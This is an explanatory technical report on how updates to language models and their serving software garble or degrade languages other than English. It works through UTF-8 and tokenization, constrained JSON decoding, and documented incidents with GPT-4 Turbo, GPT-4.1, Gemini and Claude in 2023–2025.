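# How updates to language models degrade languages other than English, and why the damage is found late

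## How an update can harm one language and spare another

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece is, picking one and adding it to the end. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them in many languages. Developers keep changing the assistants after release. They swap in newly trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), change how the software cuts text into pieces, compress the model so that it costs less to run, or rewrite code on the servers. In this report, an update is any change by the developer that alters what users receive.

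An update can damage a model's performance in another language while leaving its English unchanged. People who write in that language may then get garbled letters, an answer in a language they did not ask for, a weaker answer, or help with a harmful request that the model used to refuse. Engineers call this a regression, which means that a behaviour that worked before a change works less well after it. Part of the explanation is mechanical and starts with how many bytes it takes to store a letter.

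### From typed text to the screen

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. The Unicode standard gives each character a number, and the UTF-8 encoding writes that number in one to four bytes, depending on its size. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey finding that 98.5% of websites use UTF-8.

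| Character | Bytes in UTF-8 | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 61 | 1 |
| ä | C3 A4 | 2 |
| अ (the Devanagari letter for a short *a*) | E0 A4 85 | 3 |
| 日 ("sun" or "day" in Chinese and Japanese) | E6 97 A5 | 3 |
| a rare Chinese character for a tree stump | F0 A3 8E B4 | 4 |

The letter ä has the number 228, or 11100100 in binary. One-byte characters stop at 127, so ä needs the two-byte pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, which has eleven free bits. Padded to eleven bits, 228 becomes 00011100100. The first five bits go into the first byte and the other six into the second, which gives 11000011 10100100, or C3 A4 in hexadecimal.

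UTF-8 is designed to encode plain English differently from other text. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies that the 128 characters of ASCII, an older American character set with the unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, keep their old one-byte values, and that those values never occur inside any other character. A plain English text therefore contains only bytes from 00 to 7F, while every byte of ä, अ or 日 lies above that range. If a program mishandles only the higher bytes, the fault won't affect plain English, and a developer won't find it by testing on such text, however much they use.

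This protection covers only plain text. English writers also use characters that take several bytes, such as curly quotation marks, long dashes, the é in "café" and emoji. Firestone and colleagues found a fault in how such characters were handled by SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a fixed grammar. They gave it 100 English tweets and asked for one emoji in reply to each. The old version, which worked character by character, crashed on all 100. A new version that worked byte by byte never crashed and picked the right emoji 62% of the time.

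A model processes text as tokens rather than one byte at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or one or more bytes of a character. A tokenizer uses a fixed procedure and vocabulary to turn text into tokens and back. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. As a result, sequences that are common in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several.

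OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* uses the English sentence "tiktoken is great!" as an example. The sentence has 18 one-byte characters. The tokenizer splits it into six tokens, "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", which the model receives as the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token for English.

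For comparison, the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे (Sanskrit for "I praise Agni"), has nine Unicode characters, including vowel signs, and takes up 27 bytes. Firestone and colleagues ran it through cl100k_base, an older OpenAI vocabulary than the one in the English example, and got twelve tokens. The vocabulary splits the first letter, अ, into the tokens E0 A4 and 85, and the second, ग, into E0 A4 and 97.

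Many Devanagari characters begin with the bytes E0 A4, so that pair is common enough to have become a token, and the byte that distinguishes one letter from another is often a separate token. The fifth token, E0 A5 8D E0 A4, contains one whole character and the first two bytes of the next, and the seventh has the same structure. Newer vocabularies also have tokens that cross character boundaries. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) cites Land and Arnett's count of 874 in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

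The model receives the token numbers and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then it draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a safeguard for its Claude models called top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "tiktoken is" the model gives " great" a probability of 0.55, " fast" 0.30 and " useful" 0.149. Together these reach a threshold of 0.999, so before the draw the software drops all the other tokens, including Thai and Chinese ones, which share the remaining 0.001. A foreign character can still appear in the output if an error raises its probability before this step.

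In the Sanskrit sentence, the model often picks only part of a letter at a time. After E0 A4, the byte 85 completes अ and the byte 97 completes ग, but nothing forces the model to finish the letter. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with tokens that are not valid UTF-8 on their own can also produce sequences that are not valid UTF-8. Models learn to avoid this in training, and they learn it rather late. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion, and it did worse on rare characters than on common ones. This was one small model in its first training, and large commercial models see far more text. Still, if writing whole characters is a learned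 skill, further training could in principle disturb it while hardly affecting English.

Last, the server turns the tokens back into text. Most assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the server converts tokens as they arrive. It could convert each token of the English sentence separately and join the results. This fails at the first token of the Sanskrit sentence, because E0 A4 is only part of a character. A program that decodes it alone usually prints the replacement character, �, and loses the original bytes. The server has to hold E0 A4 until 85 arrives, then print अ. OpenAI warns programmers in its documentation that decoding single tokens can lose text. Firestone and colleagues traced the mistake through four widely used programs for serving models: Hugging Face's TGI, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang. A user reported missing and garbled characters in TGI in 2023, and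 the other three had similar problems for the same reason.

The fault spares some text in languages other than English. Firestone and colleagues also give a Serbian phrase in Cyrillic, "Град градила", which the tokenizer of Qwen3 (a model from the Chinese company Alibaba) splits into five tokens without breaking any letter. A server that converted tokens one at a time would print it correctly. In Ukrainian, which also uses Cyrillic, the result depends on the word. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) shows that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS splits the letter ґ in "обґрунтування" into two tokens, D2 and 91. A tester who checked only the Serbian phrase could therefore miss the fault in Ukrainian.

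### Where an update can intervene

A developer can change the model or any stage before or after it. Five layers matter for the cases that follow.

- Tokenizer: a new vocabulary built from text with very little Hindi in it would keep English words whole and cut every Devanagari character into three tokens.
- Post-training, the training by example answers or by reward that follows the first large pass over text: if the new examples are all in English, they can shift how the model responds in languages that nobody looked at.
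- Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money: developers often tune the rounding on a sample of text, and an English sample may protect what English needs at the expense of other languages.
- Serving: an error in the code that picks tokens or converts them to text can strike only those characters that several tokens make up.
- Transport of text between programs: if two programs disagree about the encoding, ä may reach the screen as the escape sequence \u00e4 or as the garble "Ã¤" (mojibake), while a plain "a" arrives intact.

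Some tokenizers cannot represent certain characters at all, which is worse than splitting text into small pieces. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), which explains the three-token case, assumes that every byte has its own token. *TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers in which some bytes have none. The program that built them took its starting bytes only from the sample text, so a byte that never occurred in the sample has no token, and the tokenizer cannot represent any character that contains it. The affected tokenizers in the suite were built from English text.

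Engineers can also introduce faults when they speed up the software without changing the model or vocabulary. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) covers cutting long prompts into tokens in parallel, where several processors each take a stretch of text and the program then joins the results. It shows how a join that matches tokens by their position in the text can go wrong with Chinese. One stretch may keep a character's three bytes together while the neighbouring stretch splits off the last byte. Both versions have the same position, so the program treats them as the same token, and the joined text contains the last byte twice. This puts a stray � between two characters. English letters can't be split this way because each is a single byte.

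The symptom alone seldom identifies the layer at fault. Anthropic reports that in August 2025 a misconfigured server put Thai or Chinese characters into some of Claude's English answers, with no change to the model's weights. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports misplaced Chinese that came from training instead. Researchers used English text alone to train models to forget certain facts. Afterwards Qwen2, a multilingual model from Alibaba, answered mostly in Chinese whatever the language of the question. Llama 2, a mainly English model from Meta, did not switch languages after the same training. A user who sees a Chinese character in an answer cannot tell which cause is responsible, and the developer may also need some time to find out.

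### A gap and a regression

Models usually do better in English than in languages with less training text, and that alone doesn't mean an update broke something. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly in English and 60 of the same 100 in Swahili. The 20-point difference is a gap. If an update then leaves English at 80 but lowers Swahili to 50, the 10-point drop is a regression, and the gap grows to 30 points.

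Someone who tests only the new version finds scores of 80 and 50, and cannot know how much of the gap existed before the update. Finding a regression requires asking both versions the same questions in the same language. This is hard for outsiders, because a company that replaces a model may withdraw the old one.

The score can also understate the loss. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count negative flips, questions that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such questions among those the old version got right:

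NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

In the Swahili example, at least ten questions must have flipped from right to wrong, and more may have. If the update lost 15 right answers and gained 5 new ones, the score would still be 50, but the rate would be 15 out of 60, or 25%. If it lost 8 and gained 8, the score would stay at 60 and the rate would be about 13%, so a developer who looked only at the score would see no change.

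Flips are common in practice. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) adopted the measure from image recognition research and found flips in language software after even slight changes to training. Sheng and Lu studied real updates of open Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a set of 500 short programming tasks, the old versions had between 121 and 296 usable right answers, depending on the pair of models, and the new versions got 17 to 40 of those wrong. Both versions always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison. These results show that an ordinary update loses individual right answers even when the model improves overall. None of the tests compares languages, so they don't show whether the losses fall more heavily on Swahili than on English, and an average over all languages would not show this either.

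### Wrong language, or worse answer

The damage takes two forms. The answer may contain the wrong language or script, such as an English reply to a Korean question or one Thai word in the middle of an English paragraph. Or the answer may be in the right language but worse than before, because it contains more mistakes or damaged letters, or because the model now carries out a harmful request that it used to refuse in that language.

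Researchers call answering in the wrong language "language confusion", and how much of it they find depends on what they count. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a test of 15 languages by Marchisio and colleagues, in which an answer passes only if every line is in the language the user wanted. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) counts an answer as confused if it contains a single character from an unintended script. Checking characters can catch stray letters that a program judging whole lines could well miss. But it has to allow for legitimate uses of another script, and it can't detect a French answer turning into Spanish, since both use the Latin alphabet.

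The two forms are easy to confuse in test results. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an irrelevant sentence in a foreign language before factual questions. When the sentence was in Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote 58% of its answers in Devanagari. Automatic scoring, which compared the wording with the expected answer, gave an error rate of 0.710. The researchers then read 148 of the switched answers, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were still correct. Counting these as correct lowered the error rate to 0.470. The switch was caused by the prompt, not an update, but the same scoring after an update would count a change of script as lost knowledge. In the unlearning experiment with Qwen2, scores of this kind went to zero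 for every language except Chinese, at least partly because the model had changed language rather than forgotten the material.

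## Broken letters in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini output

Between 2023 and 2026, programmers using OpenAI's and Google's models reported three faults that damaged letters outside the English alphabet but left plain English intact. Most of the evidence comes from posts on the companies' own forums. These are weaker evidence than a controlled study, but many include the exact text the programmer sent and received, so a reader can work out what happened to each letter.

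### Wrong codes in GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, under the name gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI also updated function calling, which lets a model operate other software. The programmer describes the functions of an application, and the model replies with the arguments for one of them. Suppose an application has a search function that takes one piece of text, labelled "query". When a user asks to search for a Chinese singer, the model writes {"query":"邓紫棋"}, and the application searches for that name.

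This notation is JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. In JSON, a letter can be written as itself or as an escape sequence, which consists of a backslash, a u and exactly four hexadecimal digits that give the letter's Unicode number. The number of ä is E4 in hexadecimal, so its escape sequence is \u00e4. A parser, the program that reads JSON, turns \u00e4 back into ä, so escape sequences in the raw output do no harm as long as the digits are right.

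The digits were often wrong, and the model damaged letters in other ways too. The programmer who opened *Gpt-4-1106-preview messes up function call parameters encoding*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that the new model left letters out, replaced them with random ones or wrote them as the codes used in web pages. The same call worked with gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Later posts in the thread described other kinds of damage, some of it from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a smaller model of the same generation.

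| Expected | Received | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Petição | Peti\u00e7\u00e3o | Correct escape sequences, harmless after parsing |
| técnicos | t cnicos | The é is missing |
| Çocuğunuz | u00c7ocuu011funuz | Escape sequences without backslashes, which a parser leaves as they are |
| Husøysund | Hus%C3%B8ysund | The UTF-8 bytes of ø, in the notation of web addresses |
| 邓紫棋 | \u9093\u7d2b\u68a8 | A valid escape sequence for the wrong third character |

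The Portuguese example in the first row comes from a user who sent the same request to three models. The older gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 returned a list containing "Petição Inicial", as the function required. The new GPT-4 model returned a single string instead of a list, and the string contained the escape sequences. The new GPT-3.5 model stopped in the middle of the first word, so the damage could go well beyond one letter.

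OpenAI's staff reproduced the problem, but argued at one point that most JSON parsers would already handle the output because it was technically a valid representation of the intended text. A user called zzh1996, who ran a search chatbot for Chinese-speaking friends, responded by testing two models and publishing the code. The program prompted each model ten times to search for 邓紫棋, a singer whose stage name is G.E.M. The older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, wrote the three characters directly and got them right every time, while the new one always wrote escape sequences and got the name right once.

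| Name returned by gpt-4-1106-preview | Codes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 邓紫棋 (correct) | 9093, 7d2b, 68cb | 1 |
| 邓紫梨 | 9093, 7d2b, 68a8 | 2 |
| 那紫梨 | 90a3, 7d2b, 68a8 | 5 |
| 邢紫梨 | 90a2, 7d2b, 68a8 | 1 |
| 邢紫棋 | 90a2, 7d2b, 68cb | 1 |

In eight of the ten runs the model wrote \u68a8, the code for 梨 ("pear"), instead of \u68cb, the code for 棋 ("chess"). A parser checks that four hexadecimal digits follow the \u, then produces the character with that number. Both numbers belong to common Chinese characters, so the parser accepts either, and the application searches for a nonexistent singer without reporting an error. Someone who doesn't read Chinese would see three plausible characters in the log.

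The second phrase in the test was 新型冠状病毒疫情, the Chinese term for the COVID-19 epidemic. The older model again got ten out of ten, and the new one got six. The Chinese word for a coronavirus means "crown-shaped virus". In two of the failures, the new model replaced 冠 ("crown", 51a0) with 军 ("army", 519b).

The test was small, with ten runs of two phrases, and the older model in it was a GPT-3.5 rather than a GPT-4. But 20 right answers against 7 is very unlikely to be luck, and other users in the thread made the comparison with GPT-4 itself. In the singer's name, each wrong code has the correct first two digits and an error in the last two, which suggests that the model was reproducing memorized numbers and had memorized their beginnings best. To write 棋 directly, a model needs only tokens that are frequent in Chinese text. To write it as an escape sequence, which English letters don't need,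 the model must have learned that the character's number is 68CB, and ordinary text almost never mentions that number.

OpenAI's first fix, announced in the *Gpt-4-1106-preview* thread, was for escaped characters and would bring the format closer to that of earlier models. OpenAI said it did not expect the fix to eliminate incorrect or invalid characters, and zzh1996 got the same errors after running the same program again. zzh1996 guessed that OpenAI had added a step on its servers that converted the escape sequences into characters before sending them out. Such a step would turn \u68a8 into 梨 but leave the singer's name wrong.

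A new kind of damage then appeared, which one user in the *Gpt-4-1106-preview* thread dated to about 18:00 UTC on 1 December 2023. Another user had given the model a fixed list of values that included "Procédure" and got back "ProcÃ©dure". This is mojibake, text garbled by a mismatch of encodings. UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, C3 and A9. ISO 8859-1, an older encoding for Western European languages, uses one byte per character, so the same bytes stand for Ã and ©. Emoji were garbled in the same way, and one French user could no longer get any accented letters out of the model intact. Writing on 3 December in *Gpt-4-1106-preview is not generating utf-8*, 267626850905yi (2023) also took the problem for a new bug in the latest release.

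OpenAI then said in the *Gpt-4-1106-preview* thread that it was working on the issue "at the model-level" and would leave the 1106 models as they were for now. It advised customers for whom the bug was critical to use the 0613 models from June. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on 25 January, announced gpt-4-0125-preview and said it fixed the bug in non-English text. OpenAI promised the same fix in gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, due a week later. Users who tried the new GPT-4 model that day reported in the thread that the fix worked. OpenAI did not say what had caused the bug.

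### The recurrence in GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, many programmers already relied on Structured Outputs, a feature that goes further than function calling did in 2023. The programmer supplies a schema that lists the answer's fields and the type of each, and OpenAI guarantees that the answer will fit it.

A programmer who had drafted German business documents with GPT-4o for months switched to GPT-4.1. The content improved, but many documents contained garbled letters. The programmer described this in the thread *GPT 4.1 Character Encoding Issues?*, and others reported the same problem. One sample contained "vollst\u0000e4ndiges" instead of "vollständiges" (German for "complete"). Swedish users received "fr\u0000e5ga" for "fråga" ("question"), and Spanish users received "a\u0000f1ejo" for "añejo" ("aged"). Several users wrote that GPT-4o handled the same work without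 errors.

The garbled sequence \u0000e4 has two more zeros than \u00e4, the code for "ä". A parser takes exactly four digits after the u, so it reads \u0000 as the null character and "e4" as ordinary text. The null character is one of 32 invisible control characters, numbered 0000 to 001F, once used to operate printers and terminals. The German word "vollständiges" therefore becomes "vollst", a null character and "e4ndiges".

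Other letters were damaged more badly. The word "Überwachung" (monitoring) came back as "\u000cberwachung". The correct code for Ü is 00dc, while 000c is the form feed, a character once used to make printers start a new page. Sometimes only \u0000 remained, with no trace of the letter.

Reports about other models followed. By late July 2025, Thomas had described the same error in Danish text in *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ*. The error came and went even when the request stayed the same. A user in the *GPT 4.1* thread received \u000f6 instead of ö from both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In *Model returning malformed characters in JSON response using API*, Luis reported "S\u00050" instead of "São" but didn't name the model.

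The fault also affected Cyrillic text. In *OpenAI API responses.parse with web_search_preview tool returns corrupted JSON with control characters*, leplik asked GPT-4.1 for search queries about Russian content. In the output, the word Фильмы ("films") began with control character 4, control character 2, the digit 4, control character 3 and the digit 8. The Unicode numbers of the word's first two letters are 0424 and 0438, so most of their digits survive, either as ordinary digits or as the numbers of control characters.

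GPT-5 had the fault as well. On 1 November 2025 a tester reproduced it for *GPT-5 (API) outputs garbled arguments when streaming tool calls*. The tester asked the model to find a Japanese animated series by searching in Japanese and Chinese. Its first query was in English and had no errors. The second was mostly control characters and stray digits, followed by the words "(This is garbled)".

The only controlled experiment suggests a cause other than the models' training, which most people in these threads blamed. Xiao (2026) describes it in *OpenAI won't let you “escape” freely in JSON mode*. A database at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, kept rejecting text from OpenAI's models because it contained null characters. "Crédit", for example, came out as "Cr", a null character and "e9dit". Xiao then asked GPT-4o, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, to write the escape sequences of 17 accented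 letters in upper and lower case, ten times at each of several settings for randomness, for a total of 2,380 requests.

With JSON mode on, a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON, all 2,380 of the model's answers were wrong. With it off, about 99.8% were right, and the five errors all occurred at the highest randomness settings.

Xiao next added a field in which the model could reason before it answered. For Ô, the model correctly wrote in that field that the code was 00d4, but then produced \u0000d4 in the answer field. It evidently had the right code but could not reproduce it in the answer.

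The way a server can force a model to write JSON may explain the German error. Before drawing each token, the software removes every token that would break the rules of JSON, much as top-p sampling removes improbable ones. Xiao looked at the ten most probable candidates after the model had written \u00, and all of them led to control characters.

1. The model begins an escape sequence for ä and writes \u00.
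2. The next token should be "e4", but the filter has removed it and allows only 00 to 1f.
3. The model picks 00, which completes the escape sequence for the null character.
4. Ordinary letters are allowed again, so the model writes the "e4" it had been about to write.

Someone could reasonably write such a filter. JSON requires escape sequences for control characters, but ä, 棋 and nearly all other characters can be written directly, so other escape sequences might seem unnecessary. The filter works until a model tries to use one of them, which prompts often encourage, according to Xiao. Python, a popular programming language, writes non-English letters as escape sequences by default when it converts data to JSON, and a model that sees them in its instructions tends to imitate them.

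The failure rate of 100% applies only to this test, because Xiao's prompt required escape sequences every time. In normal use, a model usually writes the letter directly, and the filter does not apply. One GPT-5 user in the thread Luis started estimated that less than 2% of apostrophes came out as \u0019 instead of \u2019. Since \u2019 is the curly apostrophe used in typeset English, English text with typographic punctuation could reveal this fault.

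Xiao calls the filter a hypothesis and notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. The evidence for it is fairly strong. The errors appeared in every OpenAI model tested on OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers, but not in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Xiao ran on separate software. The hypothesis alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o had worked for so many people. Perhaps GPT-4.1 attempts escape sequences more often and so exposed a flaw that the servers already had, or perhaps the filter changed. guidance-ai's *Low-level Guidance (llguidance)*, the documentation of a program that keeps model output to a set format, records that OpenAI began using the program for JSON schemas on 20 May 2025. The GPT-4o report from Denmark came about two months later, but nothing published connects the two events.

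Xiao's article, published in June 2026, reports the fault in GPT-5.2, the newest model it covers. There seems to be no public test for the fault in OpenAI's later models.

### Chinese characters in Gemini's Turkish

A programmer who used Google's model to analyse YouTube videos in Turkish brought the Gemini fault to light. After about a year without trouble, some answers contained Chinese characters inside Turkish words. The programmer switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the problem continued. The thread about it on Google's forum, *Gemini API*, mentions the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. The thread had eleven replies by 17 January 2026. According to an early post, the problem had started two weeks before, so it probably began in November or December 2025, or in the first days of January at the latest.

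The posted samples are detailed enough to work through. The Turkish word "dışı" ("outside") arrived as "d谋艧谋". In UTF-8 its letters have these bytes:

| Letter | Bytes in UTF-8 | The same bytes read as GBK |
|---|---|---|
| d | 64 | d |
| ı | C4 B1 | 谋 |
| ş | C5 9F | 艧 |
| ı | C4 B1 | 谋 |

GBK is an older encoding for Chinese. Like UTF-8, it stores plain English letters in one byte with their ASCII values, so the d is unchanged. A byte from 81 upwards begins a two-byte Chinese character. The special letters of Turkish take two bytes each in UTF-8, so a program that reads UTF-8 as GBK turns each of them into one Chinese character. If it then saves the result as UTF-8, 谋 becomes the three bytes E8 B0 8B, which the programmer received.

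The programmer had first suspected GB2312, a smaller Chinese encoding, or Big5, which is common in Taiwan. Another user in the thread proposed GBK. The letter ş supports GBK over GB2312 because its second byte is 9F. Second bytes in GB2312 start at A1, so ş could not have turned into a character in that encoding.

Curly apostrophes were damaged too, along with the English letter after them. Turkish puts an apostrophe between a name and its ending, as in "AJet’in" ("of AJet", an airline). The curly apostrophe has three bytes, E2 80 99, and the i after it is 69. Read as GBK, these four bytes form two Chinese characters, E2 80 and 99 69, and the i disappears. The s in an English "it’s" would disappear in the same way, but not if the apostrophe were a straight one.

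The programmer estimated that 30 to 40% of requests came back damaged but published no count, and the user who proposed GBK only repeated the figure. Both suspected that a few of Google's servers had the wrong setting and that each request went to a good or a bad one by chance. For a while the programmer believed that adding a header to the request, declaring the text to be UTF-8, had solved the problem, but the garbled text returned after a few days. Because the fault was intermittent, the header may only have seemed to work. Later the programmer also received garbled text in the Gemini app, which suggests that the programmer's own software was not the cause. Nobody from Google replied in the thread, and no confirmation from the company has come to light.

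Gemini had broken letters before, but less consistently. A user of Gemini 2.0 Flash complained in *Characters with accents are generated in lots of wrong ways* that French accented letters sometimes came back correctly and sometimes as a plain e in brackets, escape sequences or line breaks. In *Gemini 2.0 Flash Non UTF-8 Encoding Issue*, the model sometimes replaced the last letter of the Italian word "più" ("more") with a tab. The tab is character 0009 and ù is 00F9, so the model may have lost a digit, as GPT-4.1 did with Ü, but one example is not enough to tell.

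### Which layer each fault points to

A program that reads text in the wrong encoding converts every letter by the same rule. In the Turkish sample, every ı became 谋, and saving the text as GBK and reading it as UTF-8 reverses the change. Users repaired OpenAI's garbled text of December 2023 in the same way, using ISO 8859-1 instead of GBK. A few words needed the repair twice, probably because they had gone through the faulty conversion twice. This regularity is the best reason to think that both faults occurred in the transport of text, after the model had finished writing, though neither company has confirmed this. The OpenAI fault also began suddenly in two models at once, which supports the same explanation.

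Other explanations remain possible for Gemini. The model could have learned to write mojibake, which is common on the web. This seems unlikely, because it would probably then have left a letter intact now and then, and the change of model should have made some difference. Or the text that Gemini took from the videos may already have been garbled when the model read it. That would not explain the garbled output in the app unless the text the model read there was damaged too.

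GPT-4 Turbo's wrong codes follow no fixed rule. In identical requests, 邓 came back as itself, as 那 or as 邢, as one would expect if the model drew each digit from uncertain probabilities. No program can undo these errors, because a character such as 梨 is sometimes the one the user wanted. OpenAI mentioned a repair at the model level, and the repair came with a new model. Both are consistent with a fault in the model itself. This is the only one of these faults for which a company has said which part of the system was responsible.

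The cause within the model is unknown. One user reported that the errors occurred only in function calls and not when the same model wrote JSON in its ordinary answers, so it could still write the letters. Another guessed that OpenAI had trained function calling only on English examples, which would explain a great deal, but there is no evidence for this. Reports from Azure, which ran the same models, conflicted. One user saw no errors there, while another did and had heard from Microsoft's engineers that their version was about ten days behind OpenAI's.

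GPT-4.1's errors have features of both kinds. A null character followed by "e4" is almost certainly ä, so that error can be reversed, but \u000c can't be because it might stand for Ü, ü, Ì or ì, whose codes all end in c. Xiao's tests also produced several different errors for the letter Æ. This is consistent with a model choosing from whatever tokens a filter allows, in which case the fault would come from the interaction between the model and the server software.

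Users therefore recommended different remedies for the two models. For GPT-4.1, they told the model to write every letter directly, or used a setting that makes the tokens at the start of an escape sequence extremely improbable. Most found that this helped, as it should if the escape sequences were the problem. For Gemini, they advised telling the model to write only escape sequences instead, so that only plain ASCII would pass through the suspect servers.

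Following that advice could also have ruled out a wrong encoding on the way out as the cause, if Gemini had written ı as \u0131 and the text had still arrived with 谋 in it. The Turkish programmer promised to try it and later wrote that nothing had helped, but did not say whether those attempts had included the escape sequences.

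## Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's English answers

In August and September 2025, a fault put Thai and Chinese characters into some of Claude's English answers. Anthropic published much more about it than OpenAI, which said little about the causes of its own faults, or Google, which never explained the garbled Turkish. Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, all active in the same weeks, and attributes the foreign characters to one of them.

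Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It aims for the same quality on all three, but each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so an error can affect requests on one kind and not the others.

### Improbable tokens with a high probability

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API, the service through which other programs use Claude. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Anthropic's example is "สวัสดี", Thai for "hello", in the middle of an answer to an English question. The fault could also put obvious syntax errors into code.

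Top-p sampling, which drops improbable tokens before the draw, does not protect against a fault that makes a wrong token probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude has written "The capital of France is" and should give " Paris" a probability of 0.98 and the first token of สวัสดี, a common Thai greeting, one in ten million. The filter would normally drop the Thai token, but if the fault raises its probability to 0.4, the token passes the filter and the software draws it about four times in ten. One such error may produce the whole word, because the rest of the greeting is likely to follow its first letters.

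Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models. The three faults affected them as follows:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Improbable tokens, including Thai and Chinese characters in English answers |
| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | The same |
| Top-k fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes went missing |
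| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse |

Anthropic says the output corruption did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. It does not say how many requests were corrupted, only that "a small subset" of users who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai word. It does give figures for the routing error, which it says affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

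Anthropic had probably announced the same fault earlier without mentioning foreign characters. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves a notice of 29 August in which Anthropic told users of Opus 4.1 that they might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses" or trouble with tools between 25 and 28 August. Anthropic blamed an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and had already undone the update for Opus 4.1. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison wrote that the incident lasted 56.5 hours and found it notable because complaints about a model getting worse often prove unfounded.

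The models and dates in the notice fit the output corruption, though Anthropic has not said that the notice describes the same problem. One small mismatch is that, according to the notice, Anthropic was still rolling back Opus 4 on 29 August, a day after the end date in the postmortem. The notice doesn't mention Sonnet 4, which kept the faulty configuration until 2 September.

### The top-k fault

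The top-k fault is easy to confuse with the output corruption because it also occurred on TPUs, affected the choice of tokens and began at almost the same time. Anthropic dates the change that triggered the top-k fault to 25 August in one part of the postmortem and to 26 August in another. The date in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), is 26 August.

Claude's models compute the probabilities of the next token in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that does much of this arithmetic is built for fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may therefore run some operations in fp32 to save time and leave others in bf16.

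The most probable token can differ between the two formats. Suppose " great" has a probability of 0.3012 and " fast" has 0.3005. In fp32, " great" is ahead, but the two are tied in bf16 because the nearest available number to both is about 0.3008. If one operation finds the maximum in fp32, 0.3012, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 value reaches that maximum, the software discards " great", the best token, because its bf16 value is only 0.3008. This example is invented and much simpler than the real code, which has to sort probabilities held on many chips, but Anthropic describes the same result, with the most probable token sometimes disappearing from consideration.

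The fault then developed in four steps.

1. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally lost the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature sets how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.
2. In August 2025, having traced the loss to the mismatch between bf16 and fp32, they rewrote the sampling code. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause.
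3. The code also used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. It should only make mistakes about the least probable tokens on its list. Because of an error in the compiler, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together).
4. The workaround had been hiding this second error. Without it, the most probable token could go missing again.

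The error was hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The outcome depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. It then switched to exact top-k, which was no longer as slow as it once was, and moved some other operations to fp32.

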